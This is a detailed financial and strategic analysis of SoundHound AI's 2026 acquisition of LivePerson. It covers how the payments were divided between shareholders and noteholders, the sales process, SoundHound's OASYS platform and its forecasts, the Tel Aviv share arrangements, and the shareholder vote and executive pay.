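The limit on the shareholders' payment cost them only $215,467.36, which went to the noteholders, because their shares were worth $42,784,532.64 at the closing price on April 20. The amount was this small because LivePerson's share price had recently risen. The final price of about $3.33 a share was 22% above the average for the previous 30 days, which implies an average of about $2.73. If the shares had closed at that average on April 20, about $8 million would have gone to the noteholders. The rise also explains how LivePerson could advertise a 22% premium although its shareholders received no premium over the last closing price.

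The cash condition was riskier for shareholders. Each $1 million of shortfall would cost them about 8 cents a share, and a $10 million shortfall would cut their payment by nearly a quarter. SoundHound's April 17 draft would have reduced the noteholders' payment if there was a shortfall, but the noteholders refused that risk. In the last hours of negotiation, LivePerson's lawyers proposed lowering the required cash from $74 million to $71 million if the sale closed in July. LivePerson's managers said they expected no shortfall.

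The table shows how SoundHound's offer changed, in millions of dollars.

| | Letter of January 21 | Letter of March 9 | Agreement of April 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 48 | 43 | 42.8 |
| Secured noteholders | 290 (first-lien 200, second-lien 90) | 295 (first-lien 200, second-lien 95) | 261.2 |
| Holders of the 2026 convertible notes | 20.1 | 20.1 | about 20 |
| Minus LivePerson's cash | −74 | −74 | −74 |
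| Enterprise value | 284 | 284 | 250 |

Shareholders were to receive about 13% of the total payments under both the January and April terms. They gave up $5 million to the second-lien noteholders in February, then lost almost nothing when SoundHound cut its price.

Quartr's *LivePerson (LPSN) Status update summary* (2026) puts the amount the noteholders agreed to write off at more than $140 million. This seems to include the make-whole premium and other amounts due on a sale, because $261 million is only about $76 million less than the principal of the secured notes in January. The $140 million figure is a fair measure of what the noteholders could have claimed in a takeover, but it overstates what they gave up relative to no deal, since a large part of it would fall due only if someone bought LivePerson.

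Without a sale, the noteholders would have had to keep lending to a shrinking company that might go bankrupt. Based on the other parties' estimates of $150 million to $200 million, the noteholders might have recovered less from another buyer. Leaving $43 million for the shareholders was therefore probably worth it to get the sale approved.

### How well the process tested the market

Lazard contacted a wide range of potential buyers over almost five months, and 17 of them looked at confidential information. It also gave the most interested parties another chance after LivePerson received an offer. An August press release from LivePerson (2026) quoted Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote, as concluding that the sales process "appears to have been thorough". ISS was an outside reviewer, but it presumably relied largely on LivePerson's own account.

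The search is good evidence that no other buyer was ready to pay as much as SoundHound, whose final price of $250 million was still 25% above the highest other estimate. The comparison is imperfect because those estimates were informal and SoundHound was paying mostly in its own shares, whose value could change. But the estimates would have had to rise substantially to match SoundHound's price, and the customer losses in April would probably have lowered them.

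SoundHound may have been willing to pay more than it did. No competing bidder forced it to raise its offer. When SoundHound lowered its price in April, LivePerson had no other offer to fall back on, and the exclusivity agreement prevented it from looking for one. LivePerson could have given notice to end the exclusivity, but it would have risked losing its only bidder at a time when customer losses made the company harder to sell.

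The main lead LivePerson did not pursue came in late February, when a financial sponsor told Sabino that one of its companies might be interested in a merger. Sabino reported this to the working group of directors on March 6, two days after the board had authorised management to sign SoundHound's letter. Lazard thought the sponsor's company probably could not buy LivePerson, given the two businesses' relative sizes. The directors also noted that neither the sponsor nor its company had studied LivePerson, and that either would need the secured noteholders' support. SoundHound would not go ahead without exclusivity. The group decided not to continue the discussion with the sponsor.

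The decision was reasonable, but LivePerson could have learned more first. The exclusivity agreement did not take effect until March 9, so LivePerson could still have asked how much money the sponsor itself might contribute, which could have mattered more than the size of the sponsor's company. Still, neither the sponsor nor its company ever made a written proposal, and LivePerson might have lost the SoundHound deal if it had delayed for long.

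Another buyer could still make an offer after the announcement. The merger agreement restricted LivePerson's ability to seek other bids. The board could still negotiate in certain circumstances, and could accept a better bid if LivePerson paid SoundHound a termination fee. The earlier confidentiality agreements had barred potential buyers from making uninvited bids, but once LivePerson announced the sale, those restrictions either ended or allowed a confidential offer to the board.

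SoundHound first asked for a termination fee of 4% of enterprise value, or about $11 million. LivePerson countered with 4% of the value of its shares, or less than $2 million. They settled on $5 million plus SoundHound's expenses. The $5 million was nearly 12% of what the shareholders were to receive, but only 2% of enterprise value. The second percentage matters more to a rival bidder, which would also have to settle LivePerson's debt. The fee was therefore a fairly small obstacle for a buyer that valued the business at well over $250 million. Reaching a new agreement with the secured noteholders was probably a larger obstacle.

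## Why SoundHound wanted LivePerson, and the doubts

SoundHound valued LivePerson well above any other potential buyer's estimate, and it expected to earn more from LivePerson's customers than another owner could.

SoundHound AI said in its April 21 announcement that LivePerson would bring large, long-standing customers who might also buy voice software. It said the combined company could offer them one system for calls and messages, and could use the conversations on it to improve its AI.

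### The customers

Together the two companies served 25 of the Fortune 100, the hundred American companies with the highest revenue. Their customers also included 12 of the world's 15 largest banks, four of the top five airlines, and more than ten large telecommunications companies. LivePerson brought hundreds of business customers, many of which had used it for over a decade.

These totals don't show how many of the big names came from LivePerson, or how much each one spends. A bank counts as a customer whether it runs all its customer service on the software or only a trial in one department. Still, customers like these are hard to win, because a bank usually puts a new supplier through security and legal checks before connecting any software to its records. LivePerson had already been through those checks with its clients. SoundHound said voice was one of the features LivePerson's customers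 requested most often, so its sales staff would be selling something customers had already asked for.

SoundHound also hoped that a combined company with no debt would calm customers' fears about LivePerson's finances. But LivePerson's 2025 debt exchange had not brought customers back, and SoundHound was itself losing money.

### A request that starts by phone and ends in text

John Sabino, LivePerson's chief executive, said people expect to begin a complicated request on the phone and finish it by text without repeating themselves. Suppose an airline cancels a passenger's evening flight to Lisbon and she calls to rebook. A software agent checks who she is and finds two flights the next day, an early one through Madrid and a direct one in the afternoon. She wants to ask her sister, who is travelling with her, so the agent texts her both options. Forty minutes later she replies that they want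 the afternoon flight but need to sit together.

The airline's systems have to do several things before anyone, human or software, can act on that message:

- They must connect the phone number to the caller and her booking. They also need a rule on whether the identity check from the call still counts, because someone else may now be holding the phone.
- "The afternoon one" makes sense only to an agent that knows which flights the caller heard about. A transcript helps, but the agent also needs a record of what she has decided and what is still open.
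- The seats may have gone in the meantime. Either the phone agent reserved them for a while or the text agent has to look again, and both must work on the same booking so that she doesn't end up with two.
- If only an employee can move another passenger to free two adjacent seats, the request has to reach someone with that authority, who should see both the call and the texts.
- The airline's reports should treat all of this as one request. Otherwise the phone system may record a call that software resolved, although an employee had to finish the job, and containment will look better than it was.

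SoundHound had software for phone calls, while LivePerson had the messaging, the routing, the console where staff take over, and connections to many clients' own systems. Joining the two would fill a gap. Wilkinson (2026), in *SoundHound’s LivePerson Deal Targets the Biggest Omnichannel CX Gap*, an article for the trade publication CX Today, noted that many businesses still run phone and digital service separately, with different suppliers and reports. He expected savings for customer-service departments if the companies could turn their combined scale into measurable improvements.

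None of this strictly required a purchase, because a partnership could have linked the two products. LivePerson already offered phone service through its partnership with Avaya, and according to its proxy statement, it had once signed a confidentiality agreement with SoundHound for commercial discussions. Common ownership makes the work easier, because one management team can decide how to store conversations and customers can sign one contract. But engineers still have to build the links, often separately for each large client.

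### Where OASYS fits in

SoundHound launched OASYS, short for Orchestrated Agent System, two weeks after it announced the purchase.

According to SoundHound AI, a business gives the OASYS platform instructions, existing documents and transcripts of past conversations, which the platform uses to build a set of agents. It also displays the steps of the main transactions so that developers can check the logic. During a conversation, it chooses which agents to use. In the Lisbon case, one agent might handle the identity check and another the booking.

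Once the agents are in use, OASYS looks for where they perform badly, drafts changes and presents them to human experts. SoundHound calls this "self-learning", but if the experts must approve each change, the process is less independent than the term suggests. Such approval would probably help a bank, since an agent that rewrote its own refund rules would be hard to defend to a regulator.

The platform can also make an agent follow fixed steps for sensitive tasks, or ask a person for help without handing over the conversation. Constellation Research's *SoundHound AI* (2026), an August article by a technology research firm, describes a demonstration in which a shopper returned a product. Store policy required a person to approve the return, and an employee did so in the background while the shopper kept talking to the software. This should be quicker for the customer than a transfer. It also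 makes containment harder to measure, because the client has to decide whether to count a conversation as resolved by software if an employee helped.

A business can build an agent once on OASYS and use it for phone calls, texts, web chats, social media, shop kiosks and cars. According to SoundHound, the agent keeps the context when a customer switches between them. OASYS thus already covered the channels LivePerson specialised in. This weakens the argument that SoundHound needed LivePerson's technology, and suggests that it mainly wanted the customers, the connections to their systems and the tools for their staff.

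Keyvan Mohajer, SoundHound's chief executive, expects OASYS to become the AI engine behind LivePerson's service. The Conversational Cloud would probably keep carrying messages and showing them to employees, while OASYS gradually took over the automated replies.

Moving customers to OASYS risks losing some of them, because a client that has to rebuild its agents anyway may compare other suppliers. Losing many more customers would seriously hurt LivePerson, so SoundHound had good reason to be patient. By August, 30% to 45% of SoundHound's existing customers were testing OASYS or moving to it, and the company wanted 80% to 90% on it by the end of the year. But Mohajer also said that long-standing customers could switch at their own pace, since some were happy with the older products.

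### The conversation data

SoundHound expected the combined company to handle "tens of billions of customer interactions annually". That includes LivePerson's billion messages a month, or 12 billion a year. If a typical conversation ran to 20 messages, those would amount to about 600 million conversations a year, which is still a very large number but a less striking one.

Typed messages could help software respond to customers, because they show how customers describe a problem, what an employee tried and whether it worked. They would do little to help it recognise speech. General language models have already learned ordinary English from other text, but their training data contains much less about how a particular telephone company settles billing disputes. Mohajer said in August that SoundHound planned to build specialised language models from its interaction data, which he expected to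 lower costs and make the company more independent.

In the April announcement, SoundHound did not discuss whether it may train on LivePerson's conversations. The proxy statement lists the data among the reasons for the purchase but does not mention what clients have agreed to.

The answer depends on the contracts and on how SoundHound uses the data. If a bank supplies its old transcripts so that OASYS can build it an agent, the bank has chosen that use and benefits from it. Training a shared model on the same transcripts is harder to justify, because other clients, including rival banks, would benefit too. Under European data protection law, a supplier that handles personal data on a client's behalf may generally use it only as the client instructs, and buying the supplier does not extend that permission. SoundHound could ask clients for consent or remove personal details first, but some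 contracts may forbid even that, and banks and healthcare companies will probably be among the most cautious.

The data advantage is therefore the least certain part of SoundHound's case. It could be large, but SoundHound can benefit only from the conversations that clients allow it to use.

### The forecast for 2027

In April SoundHound forecast revenue of at least $350 million to $400 million for 2027, including "at least $100M" from LivePerson's long-standing customers. LivePerson had forecast revenue of $195 million to $205 million for 2026, according to Constellation Research's *SoundHound AI buys LivePerson for $43 million, builds enterprise customer base* (2026), published on the day of the announcement. SoundHound was therefore counting on only about half that amount.

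LivePerson's managers were far more optimistic. They prepared the following forecasts, in millions of dollars, assuming the company would stay independent, and gave them to SoundHound during the negotiations. Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and share-based pay.

| | April–December 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 149.5 | 183.4 | 189.4 | 205.1 |
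| Cost of providing the service | 44.5 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| Sales, research and administration | 101.4 | 129.8 | 128.1 | 130.1 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 3.6 | 2.3 | 11.2 | 23.6 |

The managers expected revenue to fall about 10% in 2027 and then grow. That would be a sharp improvement for a company whose revenue had dropped 22% in each of the previous three years. Another 22% fall from $200 million would leave $156 million in 2027, well below the managers' figure but still far above SoundHound's.

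SoundHound may have chosen a number it was sure to beat, as the words "at least" suggest. It had also just learned that a large customer was leaving. In the announcement it called the $100 million "growable", so it may have left out customers it expected to lose, or work it did not want to continue. If the figure was only cautious, revenue could turn out higher, but if SoundHound expected to lose half the revenue, it was buying a much smaller business than LivePerson's accounts showed.

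The combined forecast looks modest for the same reason. In August SoundHound expected 2026 revenue of $230 million to $260 million without LivePerson. Adding LivePerson's own 2026 forecast gives $425 million to $465 million, more than the $350 million to $400 million SoundHound had set as its minimum for 2027. SoundHound could meet that minimum even if the two businesses' combined revenue fell.

SoundHound's announcement also mentioned $500 million in revenue, but gave no year for reaching it. It called the figure a "revenue opportunity" and a level the combined business expected to reach with its existing customers. SoundHound repeated the target when the purchase closed in September, according to secwatch.observer's *SoundHound completes LivePerson acquisition; appoints John Collins CFO* (2026). Investors can check the 2027 forecast in early 2028, but they have no set date for judging whether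 SoundHound has met the $500 million target.

How ambitious the $500 million is depends mostly on how many LivePerson customers stay. If LivePerson brings in only $100 million, SoundHound's 2027 minimum implies $250 million to $300 million from the rest of the company. If LivePerson instead brings in the $183.4 million its managers forecast, the total rises to between $433 million and $483 million, and SoundHound would need only $17 million to $67 million of additional sales to reach $500 million.

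With $100 million from LivePerson, the gap is $100 million to $150 million. LivePerson probably had about 300 enterprise and mid-sized clients in 2025, judging by its hosted revenue and its average of $680,000 per client. To fill the gap alone, each would have to spend another $330,000 to $500,000 a year, or half to three-quarters more than the average client paid in 2025. SoundHound's own customers could fill part of the gap by buying messaging software. Even so, SoundHound seems more likely to reach $500 million by keeping LivePerson's clients than by selling voice software to those who remain.

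### What the price bought

SoundHound paid $250 million, about 1.25 times the roughly $200 million of revenue LivePerson expected for 2026. That price was 2.5 times the $100 million of revenue SoundHound counted on for 2027.

Houlihan Lokey, a bank that LivePerson's board hired to assess the price, compared LivePerson with eight listed companies in related businesses, including the call-centre software makers Five9 and NICE. Investors valued them at an average of 1.23 times expected 2026 revenue, so the lower ratio of 1.25 is close to normal for the industry. The higher ratio is not, since even the most expensive of the eight was worth only 1.81 times its expected 2027 revenue. Most of the eight were also in better condition than LivePerson, so even the lower ratio is a fairly high price.

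Takeovers give a wider range of prices relative to revenue. In July 2025 NICE agreed to buy Cognigy, a fast-growing German maker of AI agents for customer service, for about $955 million. That was roughly 11 times the $85 million or so of annual recurring revenue Cognigy expected in 2026. A month later the investment firm Thoma Bravo agreed to buy Verint, an older call-centre software company, for $2 billion including debt, or about 2.2 times its revenue of about $900 million. Relative to its 2026 revenue forecast, LivePerson was cheaper than both, but on SoundHound's figure for 2027 it was more expensive than Verint.

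Houlihan Lokey also used the managers' forecasts to estimate the present value of LivePerson's future cash flows, which came to $120.5 million to $188.1 million for the business as an independent company. On those assumptions, SoundHound needed cost savings and extra sales worth about $62 million to $130 million to justify the price.

SoundHound's own shares made the purchase easier to afford. They closed at $9.63 on the day of its first-quarter results in May, which valued the company at about $4.1 billion, or some 17 times its expected 2026 revenue. The share price and market value given alongside the *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) imply about 430 million shares. At that price, paying the $304 million for LivePerson's shareholders and secured lenders entirely in stock would take about 32 million new shares. SoundHound's existing shareholders would give up roughly 7% of the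 combined company for a business with about four-fifths as much revenue as their own.

This is probably the strongest financial argument for the deal, but it is easy to overrate. Investors paid 17 times revenue because they expected SoundHound to grow quickly. If much of its revenue came from a shrinking business, they might pay less for all of that revenue. A fall of only 7% in the share price would cost existing shareholders about as much as issuing the new shares did.

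### SoundHound's record with acquisitions

LivePerson was SoundHound's fifth acquisition. In the April announcement SoundHound described its record as proven and pointed to "successful integrations" of Amelia and Interactions.

SoundHound bought Amelia, which made AI agents for large companies, in August 2024 for $80 million in cash and shares, with further payments if revenue met certain targets. It forecast then that the combined company would have revenue of more than $150 million in 2025. Actual revenue was $168.9 million, though that included Interactions from September 3. According to Quartr's *SoundHound AI Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026), SoundHound's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was $113.9 million, which leaves about $55 million for the last quarter, $13 million more than in the third. Even if that whole increase came from Interactions, SoundHound would have had revenue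 of about $156 million without it, less whatever Interactions contributed in September. SoundHound therefore probably met its forecast even without Interactions, though narrowly.

By the end of 2025, SoundHound expected to make much smaller further payments to the sellers of the businesses it had acquired than it had before. Its share price explains part of the drop, but the revised odds of reaching the revenue targets suggest that at least some of those businesses were growing more slowly than SoundHound and the sellers had hoped.

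Interactions sold automated phone and text assistants to call centres. SoundHound paid $60 million upfront for it and agreed to pay more if it did well. SoundHound's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $15 million higher than a year earlier, and Interactions probably accounts for much of the increase. But revenue was about $11 million lower than in the previous quarter. SoundHound's quarterly figures are uneven because it records some licence fees all at once, so neither comparison shows clearly whether Interactions was growing.

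It was also early to call the integration a success. By April, SoundHound had owned Interactions for less than eight months, and OASYS, the platform meant to join its "previously distinct" products, did not come out until May. SoundHound had bought companies and added their revenue to its own, but it had not yet shown that it could move their customers to a common product without losing them.

LivePerson was a harder case than either. It had more revenue in 2025 than SoundHound, it was losing customers quickly, and its clients had built its platform deeply into their own systems.

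### Losses and the promise of profit

SoundHound also said the purchase would make it profitable sooner. In May, the company reported first-quarter revenue of $44.2 million, up 52%, and a net loss of $25.0 million. Its adjusted EBITDA was a loss of $26.7 million, or about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. In the second quarter, revenue rose to $61.9 million, but the net loss widened to $42.8 million.

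LivePerson's existing business would not close that gap. Its managers expected adjusted EBITDA of only $2.3 million in 2027, while SoundHound was losing money in the first quarter at a rate of about $107 million a year. LivePerson had better gross margins. Its service would cost about 28 cents per dollar of revenue to provide in 2027, compared with about 50 cents at SoundHound in the first quarter by SoundHound's adjusted measure. Most of LivePerson's money went on sales, research and administration.

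SoundHound could cut some of those costs, since the combined company would not need two finance departments or two stock-market listings. How much it had to cut depended on how many customers stayed. If LivePerson's revenue fell to $100 million and the cost of providing the service fell in proportion, about $72 million would remain to cover the $129.8 million its managers planned to spend on everything else in 2027. SoundHound would have to cut about $58 million, or 45%, of that spending to break even on this measure. Cuts that deep might include the engineers and account managers it needed to retain customers and connect the products.

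Paying LivePerson's lenders in shares also saved interest, which helps net profit but not adjusted EBITDA.

SoundHound had missed a similar goal before. In early 2025 it expected positive adjusted EBITDA by the end of that year, but its loss in the first quarter of 2026 was large. By its third-quarter report it was aiming for sustained adjusted EBITDA profits in the second half of 2027, according to Quartr. The purchase could still help SoundHound reach that goal, but mostly through cuts and renewals it had yet to achieve.

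### How analysts and investors reacted

In April, Constellation Research wrote that SoundHound had "gone dumpster diving to acquire an enterprise customer base", and suggested that others might now buy "zombie" software companies with solid customers but little growth. It found the deal notable because SoundHound's own business was doing well. The criticism is harsh, but it fits the numbers and SoundHound's emphasis on LivePerson's bank and airline customers. A buyer that mainly wanted the technology would have had less reason to dwell on them.

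By late August the firm was more positive. It thought early interest in OASYS gave SoundHound a chance to expand beyond voice, and that LivePerson might give it more large customers to sell to. Much of its article drew on a SoundHound demonstration and on Mohajer's own remarks, including his claim that OASYS was winning in demonstrations and competitive tenders. The article shows growing interest in OASYS but does less to address the earlier doubt about LivePerson.

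SoundHound's shares fell about 9% in after-hours trading, from $9.63 to $8.74, after the company released its first-quarter results. Parameter, a financial news site, reported that attention had shifted to margins, expenses and the company's acquisition plans. The fall came more than two weeks after the LivePerson announcement and on the day SoundHound reported a large loss, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought of the purchase alone.

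### Competition from language-model agents

LivePerson's board told shareholders that it faced competitors with larger budgets, more customers and wider product ranges. Some were established companies such as Salesforce, which already stores many businesses' customer records and sells AI agents that work with those records. Others were start-ups built around language models, such as Sierra, which sells customer-service agents for phone and chat. Investors valued Sierra at $10 billion in September 2025, forty times what SoundHound agreed to pay for LivePerson.

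These companies could build one agent for both voice and messaging from the start, without having to join an old voice business to an old messaging business. That makes SoundHound's promised combination less distinctive than its announcement suggested. Wilkinson also expected more suppliers to merge or extend their platforms, and more pressure on products that cannot carry a conversation from one channel to another.

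SoundHound responds that it has its own speech models and that OASYS comes prepared for particular uses, such as restaurants and call centres. Customers can also bring models from other suppliers. This makes OASYS easier to adopt, but a client can often use the same outside models with a competitor's platform or build its own agent. LivePerson's established connections to its clients' systems give SoundHound some protection, but they had not stopped customers from leaving.

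## From signing to closing, April to September 2026

SoundHound and LivePerson signed the merger agreement on April 21 and completed the sale four and a half months later. They first had to rewrite part of the agreement because LivePerson's shares also traded in Tel Aviv. LivePerson then struggled to get enough shareholders to vote, and had to postpone the decision for nearly two weeks while it collected more votes.

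### The Tel Aviv shares

Under the April agreement, all of LivePerson's shareholders were to receive SoundHound stock. Some held their LivePerson shares through the clearing house of the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange. To issue stock to them, SoundHound would have needed an Israeli prospectus, a document that tells investors about a company and its risks. SoundHound was already preparing an American prospectus, combined with LivePerson's proxy statement. An Israeli one would have meant a second regulator, more legal work and probably a delay.

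In principle, SoundHound had several ways to deal with this:

- It could prepare the Israeli prospectus and pay everyone in stock, as first agreed. But LivePerson was losing customers, and would have gone on owing interest on its notes in the meantime.
- It could list its own stock in Tel Aviv. Israel lets companies from Nasdaq do this largely with their American documents, but SoundHound would then have had a second listing to maintain for the sake of a few million dollars of stock.
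- It could ask the Israeli regulator for an exemption, with no certainty of getting one.
- It could pay the holders of Tel Aviv shares in cash.

The companies chose to pay cash for the shares held in the Tel Aviv clearing house, and on July 2 they signed an amended agreement that split the purchase into two mergers. According to LivePerson's proxy statement, a SoundHound subsidiary would first merge into LivePerson, and all other shares would be converted into SoundHound stock. Immediately afterwards, a second subsidiary would merge into LivePerson, and the Tel Aviv shares would be converted into cash.

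The companies probably used two mergers to limit appraisal, which is the right to refuse a merger's price and ask a court to value one's shares. Delaware, where LivePerson was incorporated, gives shareholders this right in some mergers. Shareholders of a listed company generally don't have it if they receive only listed stock, but they do if they have to take cash. If SoundHound had paid some of LivePerson's shareholders in stock and others in cash in a single merger, all of them might have claimed appraisal. With two mergers, only the holders of Tel Aviv shares could claim it.

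To have a court appraise their shares, shareholders had to demand appraisal in the proper form, not vote for the merger, and keep their shares in the Tel Aviv clearing house until the second merger took effect. Seeking appraisal would have been unwise, because a Delaware court excludes any value that comes from the merger itself, and LivePerson's shares were worth something in the sale largely because the secured noteholders had agreed to take less than they were owed. Houlihan Lokey, the bank that assessed the price for LivePerson's board, had valued the independent business at no more than $188.1 million, and LivePerson owed about $350 million on its secured notes. A court might have given more weight to the shares' market price, but it could also have valued them at much less than $3.33 each.

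The amended agreement capped the total cash for Tel Aviv shares at $7.5 million, enough for about 2.25 million shares at $3.33 each, or some 18% of the company. It also barred shareholders, as far as the law allowed, from moving more shares to Tel Aviv. Otherwise, holders who preferred cash could have moved their shares there, and the same $7.5 million would have been split among more people.

The limit also meant that one group could receive more per share than the other. The merger agreement set the collar at $7 to $12. If SoundHound's average share price shortly before closing was within that range, the number of SoundHound shares adjusted so that a LivePerson share was worth about $3.33. Outside the range, the number stopped adjusting, so the value rose or fell with SoundHound's stock, and the cash payment matched it up to the limit. The table shows three cases, assuming 12.85 million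 LivePerson shares in total (including those due under options and staff awards), of which 2.25 million are Tel Aviv shares.

| Average SoundHound price | SoundHound stock per LivePerson share | Value of that stock | Cash per Tel Aviv share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0.476 | $2.85 | $2.85 |
| $9 | 0.370 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| $14 | 0.277 | $3.88 | $3.33 |

Holders of Tel Aviv shares would therefore have lost as much as everyone else if SoundHound's price had been very low, but might have missed the gain if it had been very high. In practice they gave up little, because SoundHound's stock had closed at $9.63 in early May and would have had to rise by a quarter before they could miss any gain. They also received cash, while the others received stock that could fall in price before they sold it.

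### Why an unused vote counted as a no

LivePerson began mailing the proxy statement on July 9 and called a shareholder meeting for August 20. The merger needed votes in favour from more than half of all LivePerson shares, or about 6.17 million of the about 12.33 million shares listed in Google's stock data. If shareholders voted only 60% of the shares, five-sixths of those votes would have to be in favour.

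Many shareholders had little reason to vote. Someone with 100 shares stood to receive about $333 and couldn't expect to change the result. Brokers hold most small investors' shares and aren't allowed to vote them on a merger without the customer's instructions. Only people who owned shares on July 6 could vote, including those who had since sold and no longer had money at stake.

Holders of Tel Aviv shares had to do more to vote. They could get a certificate from a bank or broker showing they owned the shares on July 6, fill in a proxy card, and send both to a law firm in Tel Aviv by the evening before the meeting. Or they could use the Israeli regulator's electronic voting system, which required an access code from the bank or broker. If 2.25 million Tel Aviv shares had gone unvoted, LivePerson would have needed yes votes from about 61% of all other shares.

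LivePerson's directors and executives intended to vote for the merger but owned only about 1.7% of the shares, according to Quartr's *LivePerson (LPSN) Proxy filing summary*. The former holders of the 2026 convertible notes potentially had far more votes. They had received 39% of the company in the 2025 exchange, and many presumably still held second-lien notes, on which the merger would pay them. If they had kept all their shares and voted yes, LivePerson would have needed only about another 11%.

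### The appeals in August

Glass Lewis and ISS, two firms that advise investors on how to vote, supported the merger on August 7 and August 12, respectively. ISS found the business reasons sound and liked the payment in stock because it would let shareholders gain if the combined company did well. It also noted that nobody had publicly opposed the merger and that LivePerson had warned of bankruptcy if it stayed independent. Many investment funds follow such advice, so the recommendations probably secured some votes, but they would have done little to reach small investors who weren't paying attention.

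On August 11 LivePerson (2026) published a letter from its board warning shareholders that if they rejected the sale or did not vote, revenue could keep falling, Nasdaq could delist the shares, and the company might be unable to repay its debt. The board wrote that shareholders would "in all likelihood" receive nothing in a reorganisation. LivePerson had to correct the first version of the announcement, which had mentioned ISS before ISS published its report.

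The warning about debt was fair. LivePerson (2026) explained on its voting website that shareholders would have received nothing if the noteholders had not accepted a discount. Bankruptcy was not necessarily close, since the secured notes were not due until 2029, but LivePerson had little cash to spare.

The board described the benefits less carefully. In its letter, it promised "immediate, certain premium value", but the proxy statement warned that shareholders would not know the exact value of their payment when they voted. A low SoundHound share price or a cash shortage at LivePerson could reduce that value. The board also repeated the 22% premium, although the offer carried no premium over the last price before the announcement.

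On August 18 LivePerson (2026) appealed to shareholders again, urging them to vote "NOW" and warning that "inaction will block the merger". Two days later it still did not have enough votes.

LivePerson had prepared for a shortfall in votes by asking shareholders, in the proxy statement, to let it adjourn the meeting if it needed more time. That proposal required only a majority of the shares represented at the meeting, a much lower threshold than the merger's. Shareholders approved it, and LivePerson adjourned the meeting to September 2. The shortfall suggests that the former noteholders had sold many of the shares they received in 2025, or that very few other shareholders had voted.

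### The vote on September 2

The extra time was barely enough. secwatch.observer's *LivePerson shareholders approve SoundHound AI acquisition; closing expected Sept 4* (2026), an automated summary of LivePerson's filing, gives the votes on the merger and on a separate executive pay proposal.

| | Merger | Executive pay |
|---|---|---|
| For | 6,339,066 | 4,535,162 |
| Against | 134,018 | 1,718,785 |
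| For, as a share of votes for or against | 98% | 73% |
| For, as a share of all LivePerson shares | 51.4% | 36.8% |

Holders of another 19,874 shares abstained on the merger, which had the same effect as voting no. The yes votes exceeded half of all shares by about 173,000, or 1.4% of the total. Nearly all the shares not voted in favor belonged to holders who did not vote, who had about 5.8 million shares, or 47% of the total.

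The 98% shows that hardly anyone wanted to vote the merger down, but not that nearly all shareholders liked the terms. Some of those who didn't vote may have been unhappy with the price, and not voting was an easy way to oppose the merger. More of them had probably paid no attention, since their holdings were small and they hadn't responded to LivePerson's repeated explanations that a missing vote counted against the merger. Quartr reports that no shareholder asked a question at the September meeting.

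Turnout was about 53%, so a small organised opposition could have stopped the sale. The merger would have failed if holders of 173,000 shares had switched from yes to no, or had not voted. At $3.31 a share, someone could have bought that many for less than $600,000 before July 6. But blocking the merger would have left the buyer with shares in a company deeply in debt, so the only sensible reason to try would have been to get a better price from SoundHound or the noteholders.

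The directors and executives held 1.7%, or about 210,000 shares. If they voted all of them as they had said they would, their votes were enough to account for the whole margin.

### What the executives stood to gain

A listed American company that asks its shareholders to approve a merger generally has to let them vote on what its top executives will be paid because of the deal. The vote on LivePerson's executive pay was not binding, and the merger did not depend on it.

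Shareholders cast nearly thirteen times as many votes against the executives' merger-related pay as against the merger, although both Glass Lewis and ISS had recommended approving the pay. Even if everyone who opposed or abstained on the merger also voted against the pay, holders of at least about 1.56 million shares, roughly a quarter of the merger's yes votes, must have supported the merger and rejected the pay. These shareholders apparently accepted the need for a sale but did not think the executives should receive extra money for it after years in which the company lost most of its value.

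Their objection raises the question of how closely the executives' interests matched the shareholders'. At $3.31 a share, the directors and executives together owned stock worth about $700,000. A somewhat higher price would have made little difference to them as shareholders, but payments connected with the sale, or jobs at SoundHound, could matter much more.

LivePerson's finance chief, John Collins, became finance chief of SoundHound on the day the acquisition closed. According to secwatch.observer, he receives a salary of $465,000 a year, a target bonus of 65% of salary, and a signing bonus of $150,000. If he earns the full target bonus, his first-year cash pay will be about $917,000, more than the combined value of the LivePerson shares held by all the directors and executives. He also receives SoundHound stock units, 63% of which normally require only that he stay with the company. The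 rest are tied to performance.

Executives who expect to work for the buyer have a reason to want a deal completed, even if shareholders might get slightly more by holding out, and LivePerson's managers took part in the talks about how to divide the price between shareholders and noteholders. This does not mean that Collins or the other executives favoured SoundHound. No other buyer had made a written offer, so they had no higher bid to turn down, and someone who knows LivePerson's accounts and contracts is useful to its new owner.

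### What SoundHound paid on September 4

The purchase closed two days after the vote. SoundHound issued 0.4673 of its own shares for each LivePerson share held outside Tel Aviv and paid $3.31 in cash for each share held there. The table uses a value of $7.08 for each SoundHound share.

| | SoundHound stock | Cash | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each LivePerson share held outside Tel Aviv | 0.4673 shares | none | $3.31 |
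| Each Tel Aviv share | none | $3.31 | $3.31 |
| First-lien noteholders | 25.14 million shares | $2.5 million | $180.5 million |
| Second-lien noteholders | 11.75 million shares | $3.35 million | $86.5 million |

The $7.08 share price is $3.31 divided by 0.4673, since the agreement was meant to give both groups of shareholders the same value. It also matches the noteholders' stock. They received 36.89 million shares, worth about $261.2 million at that price, which is the amount the companies had agreed in April. The noteholders' $5.85 million of cash therefore seems to have been additional, perhaps for interest or expenses.

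At $7.08, SoundHound's average share price was only 8 cents above the bottom of the collar. For a closing on September 4, the ten trading days used to calculate it ran from August 19 to September 1, so most shareholders voted before anyone could know the average. If it had been $6.50, SoundHound would have issued only about 0.473 shares for each LivePerson share, worth $3.07.

Shareholders received 2 cents less per share than the $3.33 in the proxy statement, probably because there were slightly more shares to divide the money among. The total was about 12.9 million, including shares due under options and staff awards. LivePerson probably had all or nearly all the cash that the agreement required, because a $1 million shortfall would have lowered the payment by more than 2 cents per share.

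SoundHound's existing shareholders bore the cost of the fall in its stock as long as the price was above $7. At May's price of $9.63, SoundHound would have issued about 32 million shares to pay for LivePerson. It issued roughly 42 million, even though it paid for the Tel Aviv shares in cash. Existing shareholders gave up about 9% of the combined company instead of 7%.

Noteholders received most of the new stock, nearly 8% of the combined company, while LivePerson's former shareholders received just over 1%. The former shareholders could therefore still benefit from future gains, which ISS had counted in favour of the merger, but the potential benefit was small compared with what they had already lost. SoundHound's share price would have to rise from about $7 to $37 for their stock to be worth the $17.28 per LivePerson share that SoundHound had proposed in July 2025.

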